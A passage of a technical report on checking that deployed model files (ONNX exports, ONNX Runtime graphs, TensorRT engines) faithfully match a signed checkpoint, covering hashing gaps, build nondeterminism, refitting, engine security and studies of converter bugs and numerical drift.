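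The program that prepares the arrays for hashing must also interpret the file exactly as the runtime does. If a malformed file contains two arrays named w, the hashing program might read the first and the runtime the second. *H-CRSPV* (2026), a scheme for checking releases of large language models, therefore requires decoders to reject duplicate identifiers and fixes the byte order, number width and layout in advance. It treats any remaining ambiguity as a failure in the trusted decoding software, and its proofs do not cover such failures.

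A hash of the weights doesn't cover the graph, so it isn't enough on its own to verify a model. Replacing Mul with Add would turn 1.2x + 0.06 into x + 1.26 without changing either weight array.

The UOR Foundation's *Module value* describes a way to hash the graph and the weights together. The method sorts the operator sets, puts the nodes into a standard order that respects their dependencies, and sorts the initializers by name. It then replaces the weights and other variable-length items with their SHA-256 hashes and hashes the result to get a label for the model. Reordering the fields or initializers, or switching between raw data and a list of floats, doesn't change the label, and these differences are safe to ignore.

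The label depends on node names, the exporter's version and other metadata, so two equivalent exports can get different labels. This creates extra work for an honest verifier but doesn't help an attacker. The label also depends on the format version, according to UOR Foundation's *uor_addr/onnx/mod.rs*. The software accepts format versions only up to 13, one behind the version used by ONNX 1.23.0.

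A more serious weakness is that the documented method sorts a graph's inputs and outputs by name, although their order can affect the result. ONNX's If operator runs one of two smaller graphs and matches that graph's outputs to its own by position. Suppose one of these graphs outputs a = 5 and b = 3, and the next node subtracts the If operator's second output from its first. The result is 2 if the smaller graph lists its outputs as a, b and −2 if it lists them as b, a, but both versions get the same label because the method sorts the names first.

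The documented layout also has no entry for functions defined inside the model and doesn't mention external weight files. UOR Foundation's *uor-addr 0.2.0* is an early release, so users should test all of these cases before relying on it.

| Change | Does the model's function change? | Hash of the main file | Hashes of the weights, with names, types and shapes | UOR label, as documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
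| Different field order | No | Changes | Same | Same |
| New node name | No | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Mul becomes Add | Yes | Changes | Same | Changes |
| w and b swap values | Yes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| New weights in an external file | Yes | Same | Changes | Unspecified |
| A branch lists its outputs in another order | Yes | Changes | Same | Same |

Protobuf's advice is to write a hashing function for each use and name every field in it. For ONNX, that means deciding which fields can affect the output. A cautious verifier would keep the order of inputs and outputs, include attributes and functions, read the external files, and reject any field the program doesn't recognise.

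### Exporting an old checkpoint again

Even a good hash of the contents won't match if the exporter produces a different graph. PyTorch's ONNX export command used a TorchScript-based exporter by default through version 2.8. Version 2.9 switched the default to one based on torch.export and raised the default operator set version from 18 to 20. The same command, code and checkpoint can therefore produce a different ONNX file after a PyTorch upgrade.

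Some of the differences come from how the exporters capture the model, since the old one normally used tracing, which can drop a branch. According to PyTorch's release notes, the change may reveal capture errors that went unnoticed with the old exporter. Other differences come from the operator set. Version 20 added a single operator for GELU, a smooth function common in language models, so an exporter can write one node where version 18 needed a chain of simpler ones.

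PyTorch 2.9 still accepts settings that select the old exporter and operator set 18. Setting only the operator set fixes the operators' definitions but not which nodes the exporter uses.

Knowing that a file came from PyTorch 2.9 may not be enough to identify the exporter, because that version could fall back on the old exporter if the new one failed. PyTorch 2.10 turned this fallback off by default, deprecated dynamic_axes (the old way to declare variable dimensions), and changed how the exporter captures graphs and translates some operators. Someone who needs to reproduce an old file should therefore use the original PyTorch version and settings, and check the export log, if one survives, to see which exporter ran.

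When that isn't possible, the verifier can still repeat any folding and compare the weights in the two files with the signed checkpoint, but the graphs need a separate comparison.

### The graph that ONNX Runtime executes

After these checks, ONNX Runtime may still execute a different graph. It optimises the model when an application loads it, with nearly all optimisations on by default. The basic ones remove redundant steps and fold constants and batch normalisation, so the folded weights exist in memory but not in the file that the verifier checked.

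Further optimisations depend on the processor. On a CPU, ONNX Runtime can rearrange the data to suit the chip. On a GPU, it can replace a group of nodes with a single attention operation that uses an approximation, so the new graph is not always equal to the old one even in exact arithmetic. ONNX Runtime's developers report that the approximation has a negligible effect on a question-answering test, with scores of 87.05 and 87.03.

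An application can turn all of these optimisations off, though the model then usually runs slower. It can also optimise the model in advance and save the result as a new ONNX file. The developer can then sign that file, and the application can load it with optimisation off so ONNX Runtime doesn't rewrite the graph again. The saved file suits only compatible hardware; for example, if its layout relies on AVX2, a set of processor instructions, it needs a processor that supports them. ONNX Runtime's *ORT Format Model Runtime Optimization* describes a similar limit for fully optimised models in the runtime's own file format, which are tied to the configuration at the time of conversion.

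Saving the optimised model adds another conversion. To link the new file to the exported one, a verifier has to repeat the optimisation with the same version of ONNX Runtime, the same settings and matching hardware. The signed file then fixes the nodes and weights that ONNX Runtime loads, but the runtime still chooses how to compute each node.

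## Why two TensorRT builds of the same model can differ

TensorRT makes most of its choices about how to compute a model's nodes when a developer builds the engine, and stores them in the engine file, whereas ONNX Runtime can make these choices each time an application loads a model. The TensorRT builder chooses by timing alternative pieces of GPU code, and the timings vary slightly from run to run. Two people can therefore build engines from the same ONNX file, with the same settings and on the same model of GPU, and get different results.

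### How the builder makes an engine

A build starts when TensorRT's ONNX parser reads the file and creates a network definition, which lists the model's layers, weights, inputs and outputs. The developer chooses build settings, such as how much memory the builder may use and how thoroughly it should search for faster code.

Next, the builder simplifies the network, partly by merging layers. In the small image classifier, it can run the first convolution and the step after it, which sets negative numbers to zero, as a single kernel. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*, this saves the time to launch a second kernel and avoids writing the convolution's output to the GPU's main memory. The builder can also merge weights, as in batch-normalisation folding.

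Merging makes an engine harder to compare with the ONNX file, because the convolution's output no longer exists as a separate array. A verifier can recover it by marking it as a network output before the build. But the builder then has to keep that array and may choose different code, so the verifier would be testing a different engine from the deployed one.

The builder then looks for the fastest implementation of each layer. The candidates, called tactics, may add numbers in a different order or arrange them differently in memory. By default, the builder runs each tactic on the GPU at least four times and averages the run times.

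The fastest tactic for one layer isn't always the best for the whole model, because the GPU may have to rearrange data between layers. Suppose one tactic takes 9.8 microseconds but needs its input in a different layout, and the rearrangement takes 1 microsecond. A tactic that takes 10.1 microseconds and accepts the existing layout is then the better choice. NVIDIA says the builder minimises the total time for kernels and rearrangements, so a different choice in one layer can change the choice in the next.

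Finally, the builder writes the result to the plan file, which also includes the weights by default.

### How timing noise changes the engine

Suppose that two tactics for a convolution, A and B, take 10.1 and 10.2 microseconds on average. With invented measurements, two builds might go like this:

| | Four timings of A | Average | Four timings of B | Average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | 10.0, 10.2, 10.1, 10.1 | 10.10 | 10.2, 10.3, 10.1, 10.2 | 10.20 | A |
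| Build 2 | 10.1, 10.6, 10.1, 10.0 | 10.20 | 10.2, 10.1, 10.2, 10.1 | 10.15 | B |

A single slow run of A, perhaps because another program briefly used the GPU, was enough to change the result. Both builds are honest.

In a large model, timing noise can affect the choice of tactic in many layers. If each timing has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 microseconds, the builder will pick the slower tactic about 24 per cent of the time, and two builds will use different tactics for this layer 36 per cent of the time. If the model has ten such layers, the chance that two builds match on all of them is about 1 per cent. Doubling the number of runs to eight raises that chance, but it stays below 5 per cent.

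Timing errors are not always independent. An idle GPU runs at a low clock speed and takes a moment to speed up, so every run of the first tactic timed could be slow. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all the runs of one tactic, so NVIDIA suggests locking the clock speed as well as increasing the number of runs. Two builders using the same GPU at the same time also disturb each other's timings.

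Tactics A and B compute the same layer, so their outputs should differ only by rounding. The engine file's hash still changes with the choice of tactic, because the file contains the chosen tactic's compiled code.

Before version 11.0, the rounding differences could be much larger. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*, written for version 10, warned that two implementations could "even run at different precisions". FP16, a 16-bit format, has 10 fraction bits where FP32 has 23, so each rounding error can be about 8,000 times larger. Since version 11.0, the model must specify the precision of every array, and the builder must follow it. TensorRT 11 doesn't quantise models either, so developers do this before the build. A verifier can find the chosen precisions in the ONNX file.

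Even if an array is declared as FP32, the GPU's matrix hardware may process it in TF32, a format with only 10 fraction bits, if the build setting kTF32 allows it. A record of the build should include this setting.

### When the outputs should match

NVIDIA documents different guarantees for repeated builds, finished engines and batches of inputs. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* says that engines from repeated builds will typically not return bit-identical results.

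The differences are usually tiny, but forum user weissrael reported a larger one in *Non-deterministic TensorRT engine building*. The user built several engines on one device with the same code, and they assigned different classes to objects in the same image. The user had TensorRT 7.1.2, a very old version, and couldn't share the model, so nobody in the thread established the cause. It may have been a bug rather than ordinary timing noise.

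Once built, an engine gives the same output for the same input in the same runtime environment, according to NVIDIA, with two exceptions. Layers that generate random numbers can vary because each run changes the generator's state. Scatter layers, which write values into chosen positions of an array, can vary when two values are written to the same position. For example, if a model writes both 5 and 7 to the second position of (0, 0, 0), the result can be (0, 5, 0) or (0, 7, 0). NVIDIA asks users to report any other variation as a bug.

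Exact replay is therefore a reasonable test. If a company says that a particular engine produced an output, a verifier with the engine, the input and a matching environment can run it again and expect the same bits. A match would support the company's claim about the output but would not show which checkpoint the engine was built from.

According to NVIDIA, an engine can give different outputs for the same input depending on its position in the batch or the other inputs in the batch. Servers often wait briefly to batch several requests together, so the contents of a batch depend on who else is using the service. To replay one answer exactly, the verifier may therefore need the whole batch in its original order, including other customers' inputs.

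The build setting kDISTRIBUTIVE_INDEPENDENCE removes some of this variation by guaranteeing that identical inputs give identical outputs for certain dimensions of an array. In matrix multiplication, the guarantee doesn't cover the rows and columns of the matrices. A fully connected layer usually handles a batch by making each input a row of one matrix, so the setting may not help there. The setting can also slow the model down, and it prevents developers from including several optimisation profiles, which are ranges of input sizes, each with its own tactics.

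### Reusing the builder's choices

To repeat a build, a developer can save the tactic timings in a timing cache. If a later build uses the same network, settings and cache, the builder can reuse them instead of measuring again. NVIDIA says this can make TensorRT select the same tactics. The timings apply only to a particular GPU, CUDA version, TensorRT version and set of build options. A developer can let TensorRT ignore a mismatch, but NVIDIA advises against this because the old timings might lead to poor choices.

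An editable timing cache lets the developer choose which tactic the builder uses for a layer. The developer turns on kEDITABLE_TIMING_CACHE for the first build and keeps the cache and the log, which lists each layer's available tactics and the one the builder selected. Before the next build, the developer edits the cache to assign a tactic to the layer. In the example above, assigning A to the convolution would prevent the second build from choosing B.

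The timing cache covers the most common layer types, including convolution, pooling and matrix multiplication, but not all of them. The builder times the remaining layers again unless the developer takes other precautions. NVIDIA documents a setting that produces an error when the builder times a tactic that isn't in the cache, so a verifier can detect at least some of these gaps.

The evidence is mixed on whether reusing a timing cache makes builds reproducible, even for layers in the cache. NVIDIA's *TensorRT 10.14.1* lists a known issue in which reusing the same cache may not do so in all cases. Docs.rs' *ITimingCache*, which covers a separate product, TensorRT-RTX, says that tactics may vary "if weak typing is used". Weak typing let the builder choose the precision, and standard TensorRT removed it in version 11.0. The problem may therefore be less common now, but documentation for another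 product is weak evidence of that.

No published source appears to show that building with an editable timing cache produces bit-identical plan files. NVIDIA recommends controlling the tactics for work that needs bit-for-bit reproducibility, but two builds that use the same tactics could still produce different files. A developer can test this by building an engine twice with the same cache and comparing the hashes of the plan files. Matching hashes would be good evidence that the build is reproducible for that model and environment.

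For two builds to match, the builder must also receive the same instructions. PyTorch's *capture and replay* describes a tool that records how a program creates a network and configures the build, then repeats those steps without the original program. Replaying the instructions doesn't reproduce the GPU's timings, so a verifier would also need the timing information.

According to NVIDIA, TensorRT's Global Performance Tuner, added in version 11.1, tries different internal build options, measures the engines they produce and selects the fastest valid one. Noise can affect this comparison too. Developers who use the tuner therefore have another choice to record, and the options it selected are more useful to a verifier than a note that someone ran it.

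### Moving an engine to another machine

By default, NVIDIA only guarantees that an engine will work with the same operating system, CPU architecture, GPU model and TensorRT version used to build it. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*, TensorRT checks some of this using the plan file, which records the full TensorRT version and the GPU's compute capability (a number that identifies the features the GPU supports). If either doesn't match, the engine won't load.

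Smaller hardware differences, such as cache size or the number of processors on the GPU, only cause a warning. For example, an engine built on an RTX 4080 will usually run on an RTX 4090 with a small loss of speed, although this falls outside TensorRT's default guarantee. A successful load therefore does not show that the machine matches the build environment.

The version check is stricter than many users would expect. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* says that the usual compatibility between minor releases doesn't apply to plan files and timing caches by default. Even an update that only fixes bugs requires a new engine. A company that installs such an update will therefore have to publish a new hash even though its model hasn't changed.

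Developers can relax these limits when they build the engine:

| Option | Where the engine can run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Version compatibility | The same or later TensorRT versions, within limits | It may be slower, and the file includes a copy of a small runtime by default |
| Ampere or later | NVIDIA GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards, on supported systems | The builder excludes tactics that need particular hardware |
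| Same compute capability | GPUs with the same compute capability as the build machine | It may be slower, but usually less so than with the Ampere option |
| Build for Windows on Linux | Windows computers with x86-64 processors | The engine cannot run on the machine that built it |

TensorRT 11.5 extended the Ampere option to Linux servers with ARM processors. The option helps a verifier mainly because one file and one hash can cover several types of GPU. Without the option, a company with three types may need three engines for the same model. But NVIDIA promises repeatable outputs only within the same runtime environment, so the shared file may still give slightly different results on different GPUs.

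### Replacing the weights after a build

TensorRT can also change an engine's weights without rebuilding it, which NVIDIA's *Refitting an Engine* calls refitting. The developer must allow refitting when building the engine, and the new weights must have the same data type, count and layout as the old ones. After a successful refit, the engine behaves as if the developer had built it from a network with the new weights.

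Refitting changes the engine in memory but not the original plan file. A verifier could check the file's hash, watch the application load it, and still not know which weights the model used an hour later. TensorRT can list the weights that an application may replace, so the verifier can find out how much of the model could change.

Replacing one weight may require supplying others as well. In the folding example, w' depends on w, γ and the variance, so TensorRT cannot calculate w' from a new value of w alone. TensorRT lists any missing weights, and refitting fails until the application supplies them.

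Developers can use the same feature to make a weight-stripped engine, which leaves out some or all of the weights to save space. This is useful when the application already has the ONNX file. The build settings determine which weights stay in the engine:

| Build settings | Weights that the application can replace | Weights missing from the file |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None | None |
| kREFIT | All | None |
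| kREFIT_INDIVIDUAL | Those that the developer marks | None |
| kSTRIP_PLAN, with its default refit setting | Those that the builder doesn't need for optimisation | The same weights |
| kSTRIP_PLAN and kREFIT | All | All |
| kSTRIP_PLAN and kREFIT_INDIVIDUAL | Those that the developer marks | The same weights |

Ordinary stripping therefore doesn't remove every number that affects the output. NVIDIA gives GELU as an example of a function whose coefficients can help the builder optimise a model. A common approximation is

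0.5x(1 + tanh(0.7979(x + 0.0447x³))).

The builder can put the coefficients 0.5, 0.7979 and 0.0447 directly into a kernel that also computes a convolution, but not if the application might replace them later. With the default stripping settings, they would probably stay in the engine. Checking them in the ONNX file would not show that the engine's copies are correct.

An application restores the missing weights by loading the stripped engine and giving TensorRT's parser the ONNX file. The parser finds the weights by name and passes them to the refitting tool, which puts them into the engine. The application can then save a complete plan file, which can't be refitted unless the developer chooses to keep it refittable.

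NVIDIA says that the ONNX file used for a refit must be identical to the one used for the build, but the parser's function is documented to return "true" if it finds all the stripped weights. A file whose weights have the right names and shapes but different values might therefore pass. The application should check the ONNX file's hash before the refit.

This division lets a verifier compare the weights in the ONNX file directly with the signed checkpoint. The verifier must check the stripped engine's compiled code and any remaining constants separately. The complete plan file that the application saves afterwards has a new hash, which the verifier cannot confirm from either of the earlier hashes.

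TensorRT 11.3 introduced an option that keeps some weights out of the build. The developer gives the builder an empty placeholder that specifies only the data type and the number of values. This works for convolution and matrix-multiplication weights and for many constants. Because the builder never receives the values, it can't base its optimisations on them, so a developer could build the engine before choosing between two checkpoints with the same structure.

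Torch-TensorRT, which compiles PyTorch models without a separate ONNX file, can also reuse stripped engines. PyTorch's *Engine Caching* says that Torch-TensorRT stores each engine in a folder named with a SHA-256 hash. The hash covers the graph's operations, the input sizes and types, and the relevant build settings, but not the weights or the engine's bytes. The name helps find an engine but can't verify it, because overwriting the engine would leave the name unchanged.

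### Engines are executable code

Loading an engine amounts to running native code, so a verifier can't safely load an unknown one to inspect it. According to NVIDIA, the code runs on both the GPU and the host computer, and the file format has no sandbox to limit what it can do. NVIDIA tells users never to load engines from any source they don't fully control, including third parties and the public internet.

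TensorRT's inspection tool lists an engine's tactics, but only after TensorRT has loaded the engine. A verifier should therefore check the file's signature before loading it, and still use an isolated machine if the signer might be dishonest.

Some plan files carry additional code. A version-compatible engine normally includes its own runtime, and developers can also embed plugin libraries, which contain custom operations. TensorRT runs this code only if the application explicitly allows it. Refusing permission doesn't make an ordinary engine safe, because its compiled tactics are executable too. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* recommends treating plugin libraries with the same care as any other program.

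Timing caches carry a similar risk because they include compiled code by default. A verifier who repeats a build with someone else's cache may therefore run that person's code. NVIDIA advises users to turn off this part of the cache if the file must come from an untrusted source. The verifier could also create a new cache on a trusted machine and use the original build log to select the same tactics.

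## Failures reported by users of model converters

Two TensorRT builds can differ even when all the software works as intended. Converters also have bugs, and some of these make the converted model compute the wrong function.

A bug may stop the conversion with an error or make the runtime reject the file. It may also produce a wrong model that loads normally and returns outputs of the expected shape. Some wrong models are easy to spot. *AIPC* (2026), which describes AI agents that deploy PyTorch projects, recommends automated comparisons with the original model to catch invalid numbers, arrays in the wrong order and outputs that are all zero.

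A faulty conversion can also produce a model that gives correct outputs on most inputs. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, illustrate conversion with PyTorch's max function, which finds the largest number in each row and its position. ONNX needs two operators for this, ReduceMax for the number and ArgMax for the position. When the largest number appears twice, as in the row (7, 7, 5), a setting in ArgMax determines whether it returns the first or the last position. If a converter chose the wrong setting, the model would still be correct for every row without a tie. The max function has no weights to compare with a checkpoint, and a signature on the faulty file would still be valid.

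### Two hundred closed issues

In a study published at the software-testing conference ISSTA 2024, Jajal and colleagues first invited about 2,200 Hugging Face users to take a survey, and 92 engineers responded. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems with ONNX, 32 said they commonly had them. Crashes received 19 mentions, as did differences in performance between the original and converted models. Only 16 people explained how they dealt with problems, and five of them tested the converted model by running it. Because only 4 per cent of those invited responded, the survey may over-represent people who had problems.

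The researchers then studied GitHub issues for two converters, PyTorch's own ONNX exporter and tf2onnx, which converts TensorFlow models. They used only issues that developers had closed, because these usually contain more information about the cause. After removing questions and reports that lacked evidence such as a code change, they had 327 issues for PyTorch and 242 for tf2onnx. A check against 50 hand-labelled issues per project suggested that this filter kept just over 80 per cent of the relevant reports. They then drew 100 issues at random from each group.

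For each issue, they recorded where in the converter the failure occurred, what caused it and what the user saw. The categories came from an earlier study of deep-learning compilers. Two researchers agreed closely on a trial set of 60 issues, so one of them classified all 200. A second person checked 20 of these and agreed with all of the classifications.

About three quarters of the failures, 148 of 200, occurred during node conversion, when the converter replaces each PyTorch or TensorFlow operation with ONNX operators. Graph optimisation accounted for 19 and loading the original model for 11. Crashes made up 56 per cent of the reports and wrong models 33 per cent. The two symptoms tended to have different causes:

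| Main cause | Crashes | Wrong models |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software | 47 | 7 |
| Mishandled operator or data type | 22 | 30 |
| Wrong array shape | 9 | 11 |
| Faulty algorithm, for example in tracing or optimisation | 7 | 13 |
| Incorrect use of a programming interface | 11 | 1 |
| Other | 16 | 3 |
| Total | 112 | 65 |

Incompatible software usually causes a visible failure, but a mishandled operator or data type more often produces no error message. Node conversion mainly changes a model's operations, so comparing its weights with those in a signed checkpoint would probably miss many of the 65 wrong models.

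These figures show what kinds of failure occur and where, but not how often conversions fail, because nobody counted the conversions that worked. They may also understate the proportion of wrong models, because users always notice a crash but have to compare outputs to notice a wrong model.

The mix of bugs also depends on how people look for them. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes a two-week automated search that found 56 previously unknown bugs, 16 in ONNX Runtime and 40 in Apache TVM. Developers confirmed 42, of which 33 (79 per cent) were in optimisations, compared with about 10 per cent of the failures in the GitHub sample. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the search targeted optimisations and tested different programs.

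### Converting real and generated models

Jajal and colleagues also converted models themselves. They took 1,761 models from Hugging Face that had both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and generated another 3,544 with a program called NNSmith. They ran each original and its ONNX version on the same inputs and counted a mismatch if any output differed by 10⁻⁷ or more.

| Result | TensorFlow, real | TensorFlow, generated | PyTorch, real | PyTorch, generated |
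|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,761 | 1,820 | 1,761 | 1,724 |
| Failed in Hugging Face's own software | 456 | – | 342 | – |
| Failed in the converter | 65 | 800 | 20 | 2 |
| Failed to load in ONNX Runtime | 19 | 757 | 27 | 741 |
| Ran, but outputs differed | 9 | 220 | 11 | 100 |
| Ran, and outputs matched | 1,212 | 43 | 1,361 | 881 |

Among the real models that reached the converters, 93 per cent of the TensorFlow models and 96 per cent of the PyTorch models ran and gave matching outputs. The generated models did much worse, as only 1,244 ran and 320 of those gave different outputs.

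A converter can succeed on one checkpoint and fail on another with the same architecture. Of the T5 language-model checkpoints that reached tf2onnx, 183 converted correctly and 56 failed. The researchers could not find out why.

Individual operators did not explain why some generated models had different outputs after conversion, because the models with matching outputs used almost all the same operators. Sequences of operators were more informative. Of the 320 mismatching models, 312 contained a sequence that appeared in at least one other mismatching model and in no matching model. The converters' own test models contained very few of the sequences found in mismatching models, so the developers' tests could easily have missed such problems.

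Sequences plausibly matter, since converters often rewrite neighbouring operations together. For example, they fold a batch-normalisation layer only when it follows a suitable layer. But the evidence is weaker than 312 out of 320 suggests. For tf2onnx there were only 43 matching models, so a sequence could easily be missing from all of them by chance. The PyTorch comparison had 881 matching models, but only one of the 131 suspicious sequences occurred in more than three mismatching models. The researchers did not convert the sequences separately to see whether they caused the mismatches.

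Some of the mismatches may also have been ordinary rounding. The test's tolerance was 10⁻⁷, but neighbouring FP32 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so an output in that range could pass only if it was bit-identical. Nearly all the real models passed, but generated models can combine operations in ways that magnify a tiny rounding error. NNSmith's tolerance is 10⁻³, ten thousand times looser. Jajal and colleagues acknowledge that no tolerance is well established for this kind of test.

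### From changed labels to changed weights

Finding out why a converted model is wrong requires comparing its contents with the original's. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) reports 36 conversions of three image classifiers between four frameworks. Eleven conversions crashed. Another 15 produced models that labelled at least some pictures differently from the original, and in the worst case every label changed.

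One of these models was InceptionV3, which the researchers converted from TensorFlow to TFLite, a format for phones and other small devices. The converted model ran normally but labelled about 4 per cent of the pictures differently from the original. The researchers compared the two models' weights and found that the conversion had altered some of them. When they copied the original weights into the converted model, its labels matched the original's.

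This repair is good evidence that the altered weights caused the problem. It also makes batch-normalisation folding an unlikely explanation. Folding changes the weights correctly, so restoring the old weights in a folded model would normally make its answers worse. A verifier with the original checkpoint could have found this fault by comparing weights, without running the model on any pictures.

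It is less clear which program altered them. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the same 15 faulty conversions, attributes the changes to TensorFlow's TFLite converter in one place and to tf2onnx in another.

FetaFix automates the search by comparing the original and converted models' weights, settings, array shapes, graphs, input sizes and input preprocessing. It found 755 suspected faults and repaired 462, but these are not counts of separate bugs. The tool flags some harmless graph changes. It also treats any changed weight as a suspected fault, so it would flag a converter that folds batch normalisation correctly.

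### Bugs and ordinary rounding

The size of a difference and the number of inputs it affects can help separate a bug from rounding. In *OODTE*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) tested the ONNX Optimizer, an official tool that simplifies ONNX graphs, on 130 published models. When a model's outputs changed, they applied each of the tool's 47 rewriting steps separately to find the one responsible. They found 15 bugs, of which 12 caused crashes, two changed outputs and one produced only warnings.

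The optimised image classifiers always kept the same top answer, but 28 of the 93 changed the order or contents of their top five or top ten. Louloudakis and Rajan treat these changes as errors because the tool doesn't lower the precision of the numbers. However, rounding can also reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

A rough calculation shows how often rounding might change a top-ten list. Suppose that neighbouring scores near the top of the list are 0.2 apart on average, and that rounding changes the gap between two scores by 0.00001. About one pair in 20,000 would be close enough to swap, so at most about one list in 2,000 (0.05 per cent) would change. Nine of the 13 affected models that Louloudakis and Rajan list are at or below this level. The output of several changed for 0.02 per cent of the pictures, or about one picture in the test set of 5,500. Rounding could plausibly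 explain these cases.

That explanation is not plausible for one version of ResNet-50, whose top ten predictions changed for 13 per cent of the pictures. Louloudakis and Rajan attribute this to the optimiser, which had upgraded the file from ONNX format version 3 to version 4 without a warning. The version number isn't used in the calculation, so something else must have treated the new file differently. That may have been ONNX Runtime. Version 3 files had to list every stored weight as a replaceable input, whereas a runtime can treat the weights in a version 4 file as fixed and fold them. But correct folding should not change the top ten for 13 per cent of the pictures either.

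They traced the other output problem to the step that folds batch normalisation into a convolution. In the classifier EfficientNet-Lite4, this step should have produced one convolution with new weights. Instead, it added a chain of operations that calculated the batch-normalisation formula. The developers clearly did not intend this graph, though the chain, if correct, would compute the same function in exact arithmetic. The top answers stayed the same, but the top ten changed for 1 per cent of the pictures, which is more than the rough calculation would predict.

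### Workarounds that produce a different model

Developers who can't get a conversion to work may end up deploying a different model. For *How Do Model Export Formats Impact the Development of ML-Enabled Systems?*, Parida, Gerostathopoulos and Bogner (2025) built two small web applications, one to predict the next number in a series and one to classify film reviews. They wrote each application in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript and tried five model formats in every version, making 30 combinations. They chose the formats partly from a survey of 17 people, five of them students.

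The researchers rated how easily each model fitted into the application, and ONNX scored highest in JavaScript and TypeScript. TorchScript worked smoothly in Python, but the other two languages had no suitable runtime for it, so applications in those languages had to start a separate Python process. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements about two small models, and they measure effort rather than whether the outputs stayed the same.

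Some of the workarounds would break the link to a training record because they involved training models again, which produces new weights. The developer would then need to sign a new training record. Pickle and Joblib, a related Python format, failed to restore the TensorFlow models' weights, so the researchers switched to another framework, scikit-learn, and trained new models. They also had to retrain the TensorFlow models with a different library to use them in JavaScript.

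The film-review application also had to turn text into numbers before the model could use it. With ONNX, the researchers stored this step in a second file, which a developer would need to sign too.

### Reports about the newer PyTorch exporter

PyTorch has since replaced the exporter that Jajal and colleagues studied, so their counts describe older software. No published study appears to classify the new exporter's failures in the same way, but two cover related software. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) examines TorchDynamo, which captures graphs from Python code, and *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examines errors that make PyTorch's compiler return wrong results. Both concern torch.compile, which speeds up models within PyTorch, so their findings may not apply to ONNX export.

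Individual users have reported problems with the new exporter. In a PyTorch forum thread from late 2025, *Onnx export using Torch gives wrong results*, a user described exporting an image classifier that looks for knots. The export finished without errors, but the scores for the four quarters of one picture changed:

| Quarter | Original score | Score after export |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.07 | −2.98 |
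| 2 | −2.84 | −3.25 |
| 3 | −7.63 | −2.22 |
| 4 | −6.50 | −2.03 |

The third score changed by 5.4, about eleven million times the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers near 7.6, so ordinary rounding is not a credible explanation. But every score in the table is negative, which the user's program treats as "no knot", so a test that compared only the final answers for this picture would have missed the fault.

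The user said a new export seemed to fix the problem. That export was made with the new exporter turned off, but several other settings were also changed, so the thread does not establish whether the exporter caused the problem.

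## Measured changes in weights and outputs after conversion

Bug reports describe conversions that went wrong. To measure how much a model changes when its converter works as intended, researchers convert models under controlled conditions, run the original and converted versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

### Three definitions of equivalence

Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways a compiled classifier can match its original. M(x) denotes the original model's scores for an input x, and C(x) denotes the compiled model's.

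| Definition | What must hold | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | M(x) = C(x) | Every possible input |
| Decision equivalence | M(x) and C(x) give the highest score to the same category | Every possible input |
| Observable decision equivalence | The same as for decision equivalence | A finite sample |

Semantic equivalence depends on the scores a computer actually produces, so rounding can make two mathematically equal models semantically different. One counterexample disproves semantic or decision equivalence, but testing can't prove either because there are too many possible inputs. A 32 by 32 colour image with 256 levels per colour channel, for example, has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions.

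In a preliminary study, Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. They ran the original and compiled models on 100 randomly chosen test images for each of the 18 combinations. The scores differed in every combination, so none of the compiled models was semantically equivalent to its original, although all the decisions matched.

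The researchers report that the largest difference in each combination was between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. The smallest values are surprising because neighbouring FP32 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The paper's formula uses a logarithm with no stated base. If the logarithm is natural, the differences are between roughly 0.00001 and 0.002, which is more typical of FP32 models.

A compiler changes a decision only if it changes the scores enough to close the gap between the top two. If no score moves by more than δ, the highest can fall by δ and the runner-up can rise by δ, so the decision cannot change if the gap is larger than 2δ. With δ at one millionth, the small classifier's gap of 0.0044 is 2,200 times this threshold, but a picture with a gap of one millionth could change category.

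Pictures on which the original and converted models disagree are rare, so a small random sample will usually contain none. Agreement on 100 out of 100 inputs is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Chen and colleagues later compared compiled and original models on full test sets. For models they had not tampered with, the two versions agreed on between 99.94 and 100 per cent of the pictures. If 0.06 per cent of decisions change, a random sample of 100 has a 94 per cent chance of missing all of them. Chen and colleagues then built models that deliberately exploit the differences, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for such an input to turn up by chance.

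### Full precision and eight-bit integers

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) tested more inputs and added lower precisions. It ran four image classifiers and a text classifier through ONNX Runtime, TensorRT and two converters for phones, ExecuTorch and LiteRT. It then compared every output with PyTorch's, using 7,854 images for the image classifiers and 1,938 sentences for the text classifier.

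None of the 34 conversions that stayed strictly in FP32 changed an answer, although some scores moved by up to 0.0045. For each image model, the true share of answers changed is therefore below 0.04 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, for pictures like those in the test. TensorRT's default setting, which allows the shorter TF32 format, changed up to 9 of the 7,854 answers, and FP16 changed up to 26.

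Converting to eight-bit integers (INT8) caused much larger changes. An INT8 model stores each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127, with a shared scale that turns the whole numbers back into approximate weights. It usually stores the values passed between layers the same way. To choose scales for those values, the converter runs the model on sample inputs, a step called calibration.

| Model and converter | Answers that changed | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
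|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ResNet-50, ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 |
| ResNet-50, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
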